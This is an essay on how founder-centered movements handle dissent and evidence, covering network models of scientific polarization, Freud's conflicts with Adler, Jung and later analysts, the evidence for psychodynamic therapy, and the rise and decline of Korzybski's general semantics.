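Researchers in Zollman's model always believe their neighbors' data. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, changed this assumption. In their version everyone sees everyone's results, but each person trusts a result less when it comes from someone with different beliefs. Suppose Ian reports a result to Jill. Her new belief is a weighted average of the belief she would hold if the result were real and the belief she would hold if it were not. The weight on the first is her trust in the report:

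trust = 1 − min(1, d·m) · (1 − P)

Here d is the distance between their beliefs, m is how quickly distrust grows with distance, and P is how likely Jill thought the result was before hearing of it. If they agree completely, her trust is 1 and she takes the result at face value. Once d·m reaches 1, her trust equals P, so his report does not change her mind.

In their worked example, one researcher's belief in the new method starts at 0.6 and another's at 0.3. The first researcher tests the method and gets seven successes in ten, which raises the first researcher's belief to 0.88 but the second's only to 0.45. The gap grows from 0.3 to 0.43, so the second researcher will discount the next result more heavily, although both saw the same data and moved in the right direction.

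Such gaps can become permanent. With m at 2, people ignore anyone whose belief differs from theirs by half or more, so a skeptic at 0.40 stops listening to colleagues who have reached 0.99. The skeptic also uses only the old method, so their own work produces no new evidence. Across all their settings, about half of O'Connor and Weatherall's simulations ended in factions like this, 40 percent in agreement on the better method and 10 percent in agreement on the worse one. They warn against taking the exact shares seriously, since these depend on the settings, but more distrust reliably left more people with false beliefs. Milder distrust, with m at 1, allowed no permanent factions but made agreement take two or three times as long. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) also found, in variations on the model, that discounting neighbors' evidence delays the truth.

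Distrust is sometimes correct. Tobacco companies set up a research committee in 1954 that selectively shared misleading results about smoking, and scientists were right to discount those results. In a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, a community with one such biased member does better if the others can learn to give that member less weight. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest doubting sources whose results persistently differ from most other sources' results, as a safer rule than judging people by whether they agree with you. Members of a movement who dismiss a finding because its author rejects the founder are judging by agreement, which produces factions.

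### Evidence from real communities

O'Connor and Weatherall use Lyme disease as their example. Most physicians think that long-lasting symptoms come from earlier damage or from other illnesses, and randomized trials found no benefit from long courses of antibiotics. A minority believe the infection persists and prescribe the antibiotics anyway. Both sides treat patients and read the same articles, but the majority discounts the minority's evidence as quackery, and the minority discounts the majority's as industry influence. The case fits the model well, but they chose it as an illustration, so it shows only that the mechanism is plausible. They suggest asking independent researchers with no stake in the dispute to review the evidence, because each side might still trust people whose views are closer to its own.

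A laboratory experiment cited by Rosenstock and colleagues gives the Zollman effect some support. Groups searched for the options with the highest payoff, and less connected groups seemed to do better on the harder searches. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) ran the model on networks meant to resemble real contacts between people. A wrong consensus appeared only in the fully connected network, and only on harder problems. This was a simulation, though, and Zollman's 2025 review says that many of the field's predictions about whole groups remain untested. Nobody seems to have checked whether real research communities that share less are right more often.

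The models suggest that a founder-centered movement can benefit from independence only if results still reach its members and can still change their minds. Results spread slowly through Zollman's ring, but a good one eventually reaches everyone, and he recommends limiting information only as long as no part of the group is completely cut off. The skeptics in O'Connor and Weatherall's model hear every result, but none can change their minds. Behavior analysis, an insular but productive school, suggests that a school may meet both conditions while citing mostly its own members. A movement whose members read all their critics may still fail the second. Counts of outside citations or shared conferences therefore cannot settle whether a movement meets both conditions. Better evidence would be a case where members abandoned a claim because of a result they did not produce.

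## How did psychoanalysis treat dissenters, and what became of its science?

Sigmund Freud gave up one of his main claims early on, without an outsider forcing him to. In the 1890s he traced his patients' neuroses to sexual abuse in early childhood, because their accounts seemed to lead there. In *The History of the Psychoanalytic Movement*, written in 1914, Freud (1916) recalled that this explanation broke down because it was improbable and contradicted established facts. After a period of "absolute helplessness," he concluded that the patients had imagined the scenes, and that the fantasies concealed a sexual life that children have from their earliest years. He still believed that he had reached the false scenes "by the correct path," so he replaced his conclusion but kept his method.

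Patients said whatever came to mind while the analyst looked for wishes and memories the patients had pushed out of awareness, which Freud called repression. When the analyst came close to such material, patients often went blank or objected, which Freud called resistance. They also developed strong feelings of love or hostility toward the analyst, which Freud called transference. Repression, the unconscious and infantile sexuality became the core of the doctrine, and followers who tried to revise that core had a harder time than Freud had.

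### Adler, Stekel and Jung

From 1902 a few young doctors met at Freud's home in Vienna to learn psychoanalysis. By 1910 he had followers in several countries, and he founded the International Psychoanalytic Association. He feared that people would abuse the method once it became popular, and he wanted an official body that could tell the public "this is not psychoanalysis." He also thought the movement needed a leader, and he chose Carl Jung, a younger psychiatrist from Zurich. According to *All Psychoanalysis is Local* (Kirsner, 2012), Freud's Hungarian colleague Sándor Ferenczi suggested that Jung be president for life and vet every paper and address. The argument grew so bitter that the members postponed the discussion until the next day. Alfred Adler, a Viennese physician, said he feared "a censorship and limitation of scientific freedom." The members settled on a president with a two-year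 term.

Adler was the first to leave. He had come to think that neurosis comes from a feeling of inferiority and a drive to assert oneself, while Freud traced it to sexual wishes. In 1910 Adler and Wilhelm Stekel, another early member of Freud's Vienna group, had founded a journal and given Freud a veto over it. In 1911 the journal announced that Adler was withdrawing voluntarily as an editor, but three years later Freud wrote that he had been "obliged to bring about" the resignation. Adler also left the group and founded a Society for Free Psychoanalysis. He soon renamed his teaching Individual Psychology, and Freud wrote that he was thankful for the change.

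Freud broke with Stekel in 1912. Freud's history cites behavior that was "difficult to explain in public" and mentions no dispute about ideas. He took almost all his collaborators to a new journal, which appeared in January 1913.

Jung wrote from America in 1912 that his changes to psychoanalysis, which mainly reduced the importance of sexuality, had won over many people who had wanted nothing to do with it. Freud replied that this was nothing to boast about, because the more hard-won truths Jung gave up, the less resistance he would meet. At the Munich congress of 1913 the members reelected Jung as president, although two fifths of those present refused to support him. Freud told the congress that he could not recognize the Zurich school's ideas as a legitimate continuation of psychoanalysis.

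Freud wrote that any research that started from transference and resistance could call itself psychoanalysis, even if its results differed from his, and that Adler and Jung could think what they liked under another name. A founder can reasonably ask for that control over the name. But he also wrote that nobody could know better than he did what psychoanalysis was, so he decided which disagreements were about results and which were about foundations.

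Freud also gave reasons against his rivals' ideas. If physical inferiority caused neurosis, he argued, many more disabled people would be neurotic. But the movement had no neutral way to settle such disputes. Freud thought careful analysis of a neurotic child could settle one. Adler had already objected to one of Jung's child cases, suggesting that its material had followed a tendency "from the father." Freud treated this as a desperate excuse, but if an adult's expectations can shape what a child or patient says, another believer's analysis cannot settle the matter.

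Through these quarrels, the movement also lost its best link to academic science. Zurich was the only place where analysts could do research in a public clinic, the Burghölzli. Eugen Bleuler, who worked there, was among the most respected psychiatrists in Europe. Researchers at the clinic ran association experiments, in which a person hears a word and answers with the first word that comes to mind. Freud called this work the first bridge from experimental psychology to psychoanalysis. He welcomed the experiments as confirmation but thought analysis could do without them. Bleuler hesitated to join the psychoanalytic association, let Freud persuade him, and soon resigned over disagreements in Zurich, which cut the local group's tie to the clinic. When Bleuler published criticisms in 1913, Freud wrote that they rested on no new arguments or better observations.

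### The Committee and its rings

By the summer of 1912, Adler had left Freud's circle, Stekel was close to leaving, and Jung was drifting away. That summer Ferenczi told Ernest Jones that the ideal plan would be for men Freud had personally analyzed to be stationed in different countries. Jones, a British neurologist who later wrote Freud's biography, proposed something easier, a small "Old Guard" of trustworthy analysts. Freud liked the idea at once and wanted the group to be strictly secret. Its first members were Jones, Ferenczi, Karl Abraham of Berlin, and Otto Rank and Hanns Sachs of Vienna. Max Eitingon joined later. In 1913 Freud gave the members engraved Greek stones from his collection, which they had set in rings.

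In Jones's account, which Young and Weimer quote, members had a single definite obligation. They promised not to depart publicly from any fundamental tenet, such as repression, the unconscious or infantile sexuality, without first discussing it with the others.

This was a mild promise, since it left members free to dissent afterwards. Its effect on the evidence was more serious. Outsiders did not know about it, so anyone who saw analysts in Vienna, Berlin, Budapest and London agreeing on the core doctrine could reasonably have taken this for independent confirmation. The historian Paul Roazen speculated that Freud made the same mistake about his followers in general, believing that independent observers were confirming his findings because he never realized how strongly he influenced them. Freud's disciple Herman Nunberg recalled that authors often dropped papers that Freud had received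 badly.

The Committee did not prevent dissent either. Jones said it worked in harmony for ten years, and Sachs said five. Rank and Ferenczi broke away in the 1920s, and Abraham died. In a letter to Ferenczi, Freud wrote that he had survived the group that was supposed to succeed him.

People who knew Freud disagree about how tolerant he was. Jones thought him extremely patient with other opinions, as long as he believed that the person was sincere and not moved by "irrelevant emotion," which left Freud to judge the emotion. Jones was a partisan witness. When a researcher doubted whether one old opponent had died, Jones answered that he only needed to be sure, since "I am libeling him severely." Abram Kardiner, an American analyst, recalled that Freud supplied the whole Vienna group with patients, and saw this as a source of "loyalty and corruption." Helene Deutsch, another follower, blamed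 the disciples for becoming yes-men and said that Freud had no love for them. In 1936 Freud sent a message through his daughter Anna, asking his followers not to identify psychoanalysis with him. He probably did dislike flattery, but his followers had good reason to defer to him anyway because they depended on him for patients and standing.

### Criticism as a symptom

Many movements dismiss critics by describing their motives or defects instead of answering them, but psychoanalysis had a theory that seemed to justify this. Freud reasoned that if patients resist when an analyst brings them close to repressed material, healthy people must also resist when someone presents it to them from outside. He therefore expected their objections, and he wrote that this insight kept him from becoming bitter. He thought that healthy critics, like his patients, produced intellectual reasons for an emotional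 rejection, and that these reasons were "not exactly brilliant."

Freud insisted that resistance was a finding of his work, not an assumption. He wrote that anyone who analyzed a neurotic patient without hypnosis would meet it and could observe the patient's failures of memory. This is a fair defense of the concept, because people do avoid painful subjects and a therapist can notice a patient changing the topic.

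Attributing a critic's objection to resistance does not answer it, because a critic with a bad motive may still have a sound objection. Nor does rejection support the theory. Suppose that 90 percent of physicians would reject Freud's ideas if they were true, because of resistance, and that 90 percent would reject them if they were false. Learning that physicians reject them then multiplies the odds that they are true by 0.9/0.9, or 1, which leaves the odds unchanged.

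Freud also lacked the kind of evidence for his diagnosis of his critics that he claimed to have for his diagnoses of patients. An analyst could work with a patient for months and see whether the resistance gave way and a memory emerged. Freud admitted that he had no such way to help "seemingly normal" people overcome their resistances.

Freud decided not to answer his opponents and tried to keep his followers from answering them. He had some reason for this. An assistant at the Vienna clinic told him that he had written a book against Freud's teachings without first reading *The Interpretation of Dreams*, because colleagues had said it was not worth the trouble. But the right reply was that the man had not read the book, which anyone could check without a theory about his unconscious.

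The same habit caused more damage inside the movement, because colleagues could not simply ignore it. When Freud pointed out a slip of the pen in one of Jung's letters, Jung told him that "your technique of treating your pupils like patients is a blunder." Jung wrote that it produced either slavish sons or impudent puppies, while Freud stayed on top as the father. He also complained that nobody dared to ask Freud what he would say to a patient who analyzed the analyst instead of himself.

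By 1914 Freud partly agreed. He wrote that analysis was unsuitable for polemics because it requires the consent of the person analyzed and puts one person above the other. Anyone who uses it in a dispute must let the opponent use it in return, and then no impartial third party can be convinced. He promised to base no scientific criticism on it. But in the same essay he explained the defections as a relapse that can happen "among psychoanalysts just as among patients." He also reported Adler's remark that it was no great pleasure to stand in Freud's shadow all his life, though neither the explanation nor the remark strengthened his arguments against Adler's theory.

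### Who makes an analyst?

After the First World War, authority in psychoanalysis gradually passed from Freud to training institutes, an example of what Weber called routinization. An institute typically makes an analyst as follows:

1. It admits a candidate and assigns or approves a training analyst, a senior member whom it has authorized for this work.
2. The candidate undergoes a personal analysis with the training analyst, attends seminars, and treats patients under supervision.
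3. The institute certifies the graduate, under rules set by the International Psychoanalytic Association or, in the United States, by the American Psychoanalytic Association.
4. The institute later authorizes some of its graduates, but not others, as training analysts.

Kirsner notes that for about its first twenty years psychoanalysis had no training institutes and no compulsory analysis. Freud recommended that students be analyzed, but some analyses lasted only a few weeks, and he used them partly to teach theory and discuss the students' own patients. The change came from Berlin, where analysts opened a clinic in 1920 that became the center of training and increasingly issued diplomas. Training analyses grew longer over the years and gave senior members a very good living.

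Some of the rules had little to do with knowledge. The New York society made a personal analysis compulsory only in 1937, as analysts fleeing Europe were arriving. Some of the newcomers were training analysts who had never been analyzed. Kirsner thinks the Americans adopted the rule to stay in control.

In *Unfree associations* (1998), Kirsner examined the internal politics of the institutes in New York, Boston, Chicago and Los Angeles, and argued that analysts' own institutions played a crucial part in the decline of psychoanalysis. He found that disputes in the institutes were normally about who had the right to train, even when the members also differed about theory. He compared the choice of training analysts to the laying on of hands, because existing training analysts pass on the status and no outsider can check what it conveys. For years training analysts also reported to the institute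 on their candidates' analyses, and members used the reports in political fights. A candidate who doubted the doctrine therefore had to confide those doubts to someone who could affect their career.

Otto Kernberg, a prominent analyst, similarly thought that the training system encourages candidates to idealize and submit to their analysts, and that institutes see research as a threat because it questions what they teach. In 1986 he wrote that most institutes resembled something between a seminary and a trade school, and that they should be closer to something between an art academy and a university.

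Psychoanalysis's separation from universities made these problems harder to correct. Freud had been unhappy at the University of Vienna, and he believed psychoanalysis needed its own organizations as long as universities excluded it. As a result, institutes answered only to themselves and to the associations above them. In medicine, by contrast, national associations control their own standards, and no world body certifies doctors.

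Kirsner's four cases are all American, and he had no comparison group of institutes without training analysts, so he cannot show how much of the decline the training analyst system caused. Local control might not have helped either, since he grants that local institutes can also become closed and intensely political. He quotes the analyst Arnold Cooper's observation that psychoanalysis had moved from one or two orthodoxies to many, each "sheltered under its own guru." Kirsner also concedes that psychoanalysis would not have become so influential so quickly without its guild and its movement. The International Psychoanalytic Association had about 12,000 members when he wrote, so psychoanalysis had succeeded in surviving as an organization.

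### Horney, Fromm and Sullivan

In the 1930s, Karen Horney, Erich Fromm and Harry Stack Sullivan, three analysts in the United States, offered a popular alternative to Freud. They thought that he had overrated instinct and that culture and relationships do more to shape neurosis, and Horney also criticized his account of women. Their ideas, known as neo-Freudianism, influenced therapists, social scientists and general readers until the late 1950s, but by the 1980s they had almost no organized school. *Why Do Schools of Thought Fail?* (McLaughlin, 1998) tries to explain the collapse.

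Horney had a medical degree and was a founder of the Berlin institute. She published a sharp critique of Freud in 1939, and the New York Psychoanalytic Institute demoted her from instructor to lecturer in 1941. She resigned with seven allies, denounced the institute's dogmatism, and founded a rival association and institute.

Within two years the rebels treated Fromm much the same way. He was a sociologist without a medical degree, and in 1941 the attorney general of California had ruled that analysis by non-physicians broke state law. Some of Horney's colleagues hoped the association would merge with a medical school and wanted to deny non-physicians full membership. In January 1943 students petitioned for Fromm to teach analytic technique. The faculty refused, he threatened to resign, and the association, led by Horney, revoked his right to train analysts. He left with Sullivan and others,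 who set up the William Alanson White Institute.

Horney and Fromm had also been lovers, and other historians had blamed personal quarrels for the school's failure. McLaughlin gives more weight to the position of American analysts at the time, who wanted both to keep Freud's theory pure, as a sect would, and to gain recognition from the medical profession. They therefore had two reasons to reject Fromm, who was a revisionist and not a physician.

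Horney and Fromm further angered the analysts who ran the institutes by writing bestsellers, which let them reach readers, patients and students without the institutes' approval. In a 1942 review of Fromm's *Escape from Freedom*, the psychiatrist Karl Menninger said that Fromm wrote as if "he considered himself a psychoanalyst" and complained that he cited almost no psychoanalysts. Menninger also demanded that anyone revising Freud do so on empirical and experimental grounds, which was fair, though Freud's defenders had not met that standard themselves.

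Fromm could ignore such attacks because he had a salary from the Institute for Social Research, a group of Marxist scholars, and later had royalties. An ordinary young analyst finished training at nearly 40, deep in debt and dependent on senior colleagues for patients. But independence also gave Fromm little reason to build an institution in the United States, and in 1950 he moved to Mexico. Sullivan had died in 1949, and Horney died in 1952. That left Fromm, a Marxist celebrity whom orthodox analysts detested, as the public face of neo-Freudianism. He lived until 1980.

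McLaughlin thinks the school might have survived if Fromm had died in the 1950s and Horney and Sullivan had lived into the 1960s. Nobody can test that, but Sullivan's later reputation indirectly supports it. Sullivan made his criticisms in obscure prose in technical journals. He trained many analysts, who turned his lectures into books after his death, and he had friends among Chicago's social scientists. His ideas eventually entered mainstream psychoanalysis as interpersonal psychoanalysis. Horney's partly did too, after feminists rediscovered her in the 1970s. The comparison covers only three people, who differed in many ways, but it suggests that a dissenter's ideas needed students and a training base to last within psychoanalysis, and that being right or widely read was not enough.

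### Who still cites Freud?

Yeung (2021), in *Is the Influence of Freud Declining in Psychology and Psychiatry?*, collected 42,571 papers from 1956 to 2020 that cite Freud and calculated their share of each field's papers.

| Field | Share citing Freud, earlier | Share citing Freud, recently |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | About 3% in the late 1950s | About 1% in the 2010s |
| Psychiatry | 4 to 4.5% in the late 1950s | Just under 0.5% in the 2010s |
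| Psychoanalysis | 10 to 20% before the 1980s | 25 to 30% since the 2000s |

The remaining 1 percent in psychology overstates outside interest, because the database files psychoanalytic journals under psychology. Excluding those journals halves the figure. Three of them supplied about a quarter of all the psychology papers that cited Freud. The share of papers citing Freud rose within psychoanalysis while it fell in the neighboring sciences, so analysts increasingly cite Freud to one another. The share also rose slightly in literature. A survey of American undergraduate courses with psychoanalytic content, which Yeung cites, found 60 percent in humanities departments and 14 percent in psychology.

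The number of papers citing Freud rose steadily, but the shares fell because the rest of psychology and psychiatry grew faster. The database also added many journals in some fields at particular dates, which may distort the trends. Yeung did not separate papers that support Freud from those that attack him. He also warns that some of Freud's ideas may be cited less because they have become common knowledge.

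Outside academic papers, the pattern depends on the language. Haslam and Ye (2019), in *Freudian Slip?*, tracked psychoanalytic terms in millions of digitized books. In English, use of 55 terms peaked in the 1950s, the 1970s and the early 1990s, then fell by an average of 59 percent between 1993 and 2008. In French, the terms became common later and did not decline. By 2008 they were more than eight times as frequent in French books as in English. The same new evidence would have been available in both languages, so evidence alone can't explain the difference. Haslam and Ye point to the close ties between psychoanalysis and French philosophy, and to French clinicians' slower adoption of rival therapies.

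### The trials

Most trials test psychodynamic therapy rather than the long analysis that Freud practiced. This descendant of psychoanalysis is often much shorter, but it still addresses unconscious conflicts, early experience and the patient's relationship with the therapist.

Psychodynamic researchers admit that testing came late. In *The Evidence-Base for Psychodynamic Psychotherapy With Children and Adolescents*, Midgley, Mortimer and colleagues (2021) write that their field "has been slow" to assess its effectiveness. Several of them work at clinics with roots in psychoanalysis. According to *Psychodynamic Therapies for the Treatment of Substance Addictions*, the field turned to evidence-based research only in the last few decades, after a long period in which clinicians built theories from their own cases.

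The most favorable assessment is an umbrella review, which reviews existing meta-analyses, each of which pools many trials. Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically supported psychodynamic psychotherapy for common mental disorders*, published the plan in advance, which makes it harder to adjust the rules to suit the results. The finished review appeared in 2023. At least two raters judged each meta-analysis, and the reviewers graded the quality of the evidence for four groups of disorders:

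| Disorders | Evidence that the therapy beats control conditions | Evidence that it matches other active therapies |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | High quality | Moderate quality |
| Somatic symptom disorders, with distressing bodily symptoms | High quality | Moderate quality |
| Anxiety disorders | Moderate quality | Moderate quality |
| Personality disorders | Moderate quality | Moderate quality |

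Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, reports medium effect sizes for anxiety, from studies with 565 participants in total, and for personality disorders. By convention, a medium effect means that the average scores of treated and comparison patients differ by about half a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores typically vary. The average treated patient then does better than about 69 percent of the comparison group.

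The reviewers were not neutral. They included researchers who had spent years studying psychodynamic therapy, and one of the team's affiliations was the International Psychoanalytic University in Berlin. They strongly recommended the therapy and judged the weaknesses in its evidence comparable to those in the evidence for other established therapies. The published plan and the formal grading limit how far their sympathies could shape the result. *Meta-epidemiological assessment and evaluation of certainty of evidence in systematic reviews* (2025) is the plan for a further umbrella review, which will grade the evidence for psychodynamic and cognitive behavioral therapy together. It mentions the critics' main complaint, the lack of large trials.

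Newer work supports that complaint. *The Efficacy of Experiential Dynamic Therapies* (2025) covers versions of the therapy that help patients face feelings they avoid. It includes 57 trials with 4,330 participants in total. The oldest trial dates from 1978, about eighty years after Freud began. Half of the trials had 57 participants or fewer. A trial of that size, with patients divided equally between two therapies, has a margin of error of about half a standard deviation either way, so it could miss a medium difference between the therapies.

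The same problem affects *Comparative Efficacy of Brief Psychoanalytic Psychotherapy and Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (2026), a trial in generalized anxiety disorder (persistent, excessive worry). Over 12 weeks, average anxiety scores fell by more than half with both therapies and hardly changed among patients on a waiting list. The two therapies did not differ significantly, but this does not prove that they are equally effective. Waiting-list patients also know that they are not being treated, which tends to make any treatment look more effective than it is.

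Psychodynamic therapy is useful even if it is only about as good as other therapies. Norén, Lindqvist and colleagues (2026) note in *Short-term psychodynamic psychotherapy for social anxiety disorder* that a substantial proportion of patients with that disorder do not respond to established treatments, and some of them may do better with another kind.

### Why the therapy fared better than the theory

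Outsiders could measure patients' symptoms. A researcher who thinks Freud was wrong about everything can still assign depressed patients to treatments at random and count who recovers. But such a trial doesn't test Freud's theory of the Oedipus complex, which holds that small children desire one parent and see the other as a rival. Analysts had supported claims like that mainly with evidence from analyses they conducted and interpreted themselves.

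Good results for the therapy do not show that the theory is right either. Cognitive behavioral therapists attribute anxiety to distorted thinking and unhelpful habits, while psychodynamic therapists attribute it to unresolved conflicts. If patients improve about equally with both, their improvement does not show which explanation is right. The therapies may work partly through things they share, such as regular attention from someone who takes the patient seriously. The 2023 review also found evidence on how psychodynamic therapy produces change. This evidence comes closer to testing the theory, but even if it showed, for instance, that patients improve as they come to understand their relationships, it would not show that Freud was right about infancy.

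Psychoanalysts also dropped or softened much of the theory themselves. Young and Weimer point out that analysts no longer think it worth debating whether the Oedipus complex is central, or whether Jung was right to reject Freud's view that dreams disguise their meaning. People had once lost their place in the movement over ideas much like these. Psychoanalysis might have changed just as slowly without the expulsions, but it did lose people who had started making some of the necessary corrections, and it had few outsiders who could make them instead.

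Some psychoanalytic ideas did well after researchers separated them from psychoanalysis's vocabulary and institutes. Haslam and Ye give the example of attachment theory, which describes how infants bond with their caregivers. The psychoanalyst John Bowlby developed it, and psychologists test it by watching how a small child reacts when a parent leaves the room and comes back. Observers need training to score the child's behavior, but they don't need to have undergone psychoanalysis.

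## Why did general semantics fade after its founder died?

Alfred Korzybski, a Polish count and engineer with no medical training, spent two years in the 1920s observing patients at St. Elizabeths Hospital in Washington, guided by the psychiatrist William Alanson White. According to the Institute of General Semantics' *Alfred Korzybski*, he came out of the First World War wondering why people advance so fast in science and engineering yet go on misunderstanding and hating one another. He decided that people could apply engineers' habits of mind to their daily lives, and he explained how in *Science and Sanity* (1933). He called the method general semantics.

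### The map is not the territory

Korzybski compared words to maps because a word leaves out most of the thing it names, just as a map leaves out most of the territory. He thought much human misery came from reacting to words as though they were the things they name. He blamed ordinary language for encouraging this mistake, especially the verb "to be" and the either-or logic he traced to Aristotle.

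Suppose a teacher expects thirty essays, receives 28, and says, "Students are lazy." In Korzybski's terms she has moved up through several levels of abstraction:

1. Two students don't hand in essays, for reasons she does not know.
2. She sees 28 essays on her desk.
3. She describes this: "Two essays are missing."
4. She infers a cause: "Those two students are lazy."
5. She generalizes: "Students are lazy."

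She goes wrong if she treats the last statement as something she saw. Korzybski's followers use several devices to guard against this. *Why did General Semantics fail?* (Sempere, 2019) takes some of them from a modern handbook. Indexing numbers the members of a group, as a reminder that student₁ is not student₂ and that she has learned nothing about the other 28. Dating attaches a time, because student₁ in May may differ from student₁ in September. Adding "etc." is a reminder that there is always more to know, such as whether a student has a sick parent. Some followers also avoid saying that a person "is" a label. The teacher's sentence then becomes "Student₁ and student₂ had not handed in their essays by May 3, etc." This is clumsy, but a teacher who thinks this way is more likely to ask the two students what happened.

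This is sensible advice, but Korzybski thought he had a general theory of sanity, and he gave a neurological explanation of why the training should improve people's health.

### The Institute and its seminars

Two psychiatrists at the University of Chicago's student health service wanted Korzybski nearby, and Cornelius Crane, an heir to a plumbing fortune, gave $25,000 to start the Institute of General Semantics in Chicago in 1938. According to Levinson's *A Brief History of the Institute of General Semantics*, the first seminar consisted of twelve evening lectures by Korzybski over six weeks. The novelist Robert Heinlein and the psychologist Abraham Maslow later took Institute courses. By 1940, students or professors from 138 colleges and universities had attended.

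Korzybski's student Irving Lee, a professor of public speaking at Northwestern University, came to see a weakness in the seminars when he took golf lessons. His coach watched him swing, told him what to change, and watched again. Lee (1952) wrote in *General Semantics 1952* that Korzybski's students got 36 hours of theory and advice, then went off to apply it alone. Korzybski worked closely with some of them on their own problems, but the Institute had no place to practice correcting a particular error while a teacher watched, and no way to test what anyone had learned.

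### Hayakawa's society

By 1942 the Institute was short of money, so Korzybski's Chicago students founded the Society for General Semantics to raise some. The Society kept five dollars of each member's annual dues and passed the rest to the Institute. In 1943 the Society started a journal, *ETC.*, with S. I. Hayakawa, a young professor of English, as editor.

The most detailed account of what followed is *Korzybski* (Kodish, 2014), a biography by a teacher of general semantics who takes Korzybski's side. Kodish reports that at a seminar in August 1939, Hayakawa seemed enthusiastic and Korzybski helped edit the draft of Hayakawa's textbook, *Language in Action*. The book became a Book-of-the-Month Club selection in 1941, and many people came to see Hayakawa as the movement's spokesman. Korzybski thought the book watered down his system. Hayakawa had never sat through a complete seminar and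 usually fell asleep in the lectures, which he later said repeated things he already knew.

By 1944 Korzybski was complaining that Hayakawa did not consult him about the journal. In 1947 he resigned as its consulting editor, protesting that it was degenerating into "just another magazine." Hayakawa came to regard the Institute's courses as "religious indoctrination" and said that Korzybski encouraged a kind of cult.

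Each side attributed motives to the other. Hayakawa said the sales of his textbook made Korzybski resentful. Kodish suggests that Hayakawa was projecting his own problems onto Korzybski, had a strong drive for power, and cast himself as a disobedient son. Freud's circle had explained its defectors in much the same way, and here too the explanations had no bearing on whether the seminars taught anyone to think better.

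The quarrel also concerned money. People confused the two organizations, and Stockdale's *The Institute and the Society* (2003) quotes a man who had sent the Society $15 he had pledged to the Institute. Hayakawa had told him that "financially it's all the same thing." In 1946 the Society, in financial trouble itself, stopped automatically sharing its dues with the Institute. The Institute then began selling memberships to the people on the mailing list it had been lending to the Society. Kodish adds that the Society had failed at two of the main jobs its founders gave it, funding the Institute and winning it wider recognition.

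In 1949 the Society's president, Francis Chisholm, ran for reelection on a plan to merge it with Korzybski's Institute of General Semantics. Korzybski supported him. Hayakawa ran against Chisholm and won, arguing that general semantics was bigger than Korzybski and that the Society was "built on the subject and not the man." Korzybski died on March 1, 1950.

### Growth, then decline

General semantics kept growing after its founder died. The Society had about 1,800 members in 1949 and more than 9,000 in 1968. Marjorie Kendig, who had worked with Korzybski since the 1930s, took over the Institute and kept its membership at 700 to 750 for two decades. Stockdale, who worked for both organizations, dates their combined peak to 1968–1970. After that, both steadily lost members.

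Hayakawa's departure came at the turning point, in 1970, when he gave up editing *ETC.* after 26 years because he had become president of San Francisco State College. He had described the Society as built on a subject, but it had also depended on him, since his fame had drawn many of its members. The Institute had never depended on him in the same way, yet it declined too, so his departure cannot be the whole explanation.

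The training also got shorter. According to an Institute account that Sempere quotes, seminars went from about three weeks to twelve days, then eight, and finally to weekends. The Institute's newsletter, Time-Bindings (2003), listed three weekend seminars and one six-day workshop for 2004.

By October 2003 the Society had run out of operating money. The Institute had received large bequests from loyal members, and the two merged in January 2004 under the Institute's name. In 2007 some trustees proposed handing everything over to Texas Christian University, but the majority preferred to cut costs and stay independent. By 2013 volunteers were running the Institute, and Levinson, then its president, described its finances as sound.

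General semantics still has an active organization, though it operates on a much smaller scale than in 1968. The Institute of General Semantics held seminars, an online course and symposia in 2025 and 2026. In October 2026 the science fiction writer Ted Chiang was the featured speaker at its 74th annual Korzybski lecture, with a talk titled "No Machine Has Passed the Turing Test."

### Did the training work?

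*Experimental Results of Training in General Semantics upon Intelligence-Test Scores* (Trainor, 1938) reports an early experiment on the training's effects. Trainor gave an intelligence test to 30 students at a teachers' college, trained them for six weeks and tested them again. With only one group, the experiment could not separate the effect of training from the effect of practice, since people usually do better on a test they have taken before. Kendig's school in Kansas City used general semantics across much of its teaching and, as Kodish describes, compared its pupils' scores with those of 145 other private schools. The pupils were not a random sample, and a school's scores can change for many reasons.

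Lee acknowledged how little anyone knew about the effects of the training. In 1950 he could offer testimony that students had become less defensive and "a bit more livable-with." Two years later he reported that teaching the principles to policemen, foremen and schoolteachers had observable but undramatic effects. He also said that nobody had produced a validated test of the errors the training was supposed to correct.

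Two later studies had proper comparison groups. In the larger, *A Language Approach to Prejudice*, Black worked with 277 eleventh-year students at a Bronx high school. Four English teachers each taught one ordinary English class, one with lessons against prejudice, and one with lessons in general semantics, many adapted from Minteer's *Words and What They Do To You* (1953). The three groups were similar in age, sex, intelligence and ethnic background. Before and after the six weeks of classes, students filled in questionnaires on how close they would let other ethnic groups come, how much they disliked outsiders, and how authoritarian they were. Average scores on all three measures fell in the general semantics group and rose in the other two groups.

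Students may simply have learned which answers their teachers wanted, although the anti-prejudice lessons gave the same hint and that group's scores mostly rose more than those of the ordinary English classes. A bigger problem is that Black matched his groups instead of assigning students at random, and he had only about a dozen classes, so a few unruly or friendly ones could have shifted the averages. He reports the direction of the changes in his article but not their size.

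Levinson, in *A General Semantics Approach to Reducing Student Alienation*, did assign students at random, dividing 70 alienated eighth and ninth graders into ten groups of seven. Half the groups had 16 weekly lessons in general semantics, and the other half had ordinary guidance lessons. A questionnaire measured how powerless and how detached the students felt, and how far they rejected the school's goals. The general semantics groups improved more on all three measures, and the odds of chance alone producing so large a difference were less than 1 in 1,000. That figure probably overstates the evidence, because it is calculated as if the 70 students were independent cases, when members of a small discussion group influence one another.

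Both researchers were committed to the method. Black wrote that he was already convinced, and a general semantics foundation helped pay for his study. Levinson later became the Institute's president. Nobody without a stake in general semantics seems to have repeated either study. Both studies measured teenagers' attitudes shortly after a school course, so they show little about whether Korzybski's seminars made adults think better.

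Hayakawa saw little need to test whether studying semantics made students think better. He wrote that they could not study it "without beginning to be critical and thoughtful" (Hayakawa, 1963). His own examples are less encouraging, because the students in them begin by spotting other people's errors, such as a father's "two-valued orientation," which shows that they have learned the vocabulary.

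### Which explanations fit?

Sempere saw general semantics as an earlier version of the rationalist community and wrote his short essay to learn what to avoid. He presents his explanations as possibilities.

The rivalry between the Society and the Institute certainly wasted money and effort in the 1940s, but the Society grew most afterwards. The split probably harmed the movement's training more than its popularity. Thousands of people read the Society's magazine, whose editor thought little of the seminars, while the Institute that ran them had barely enough money to operate.

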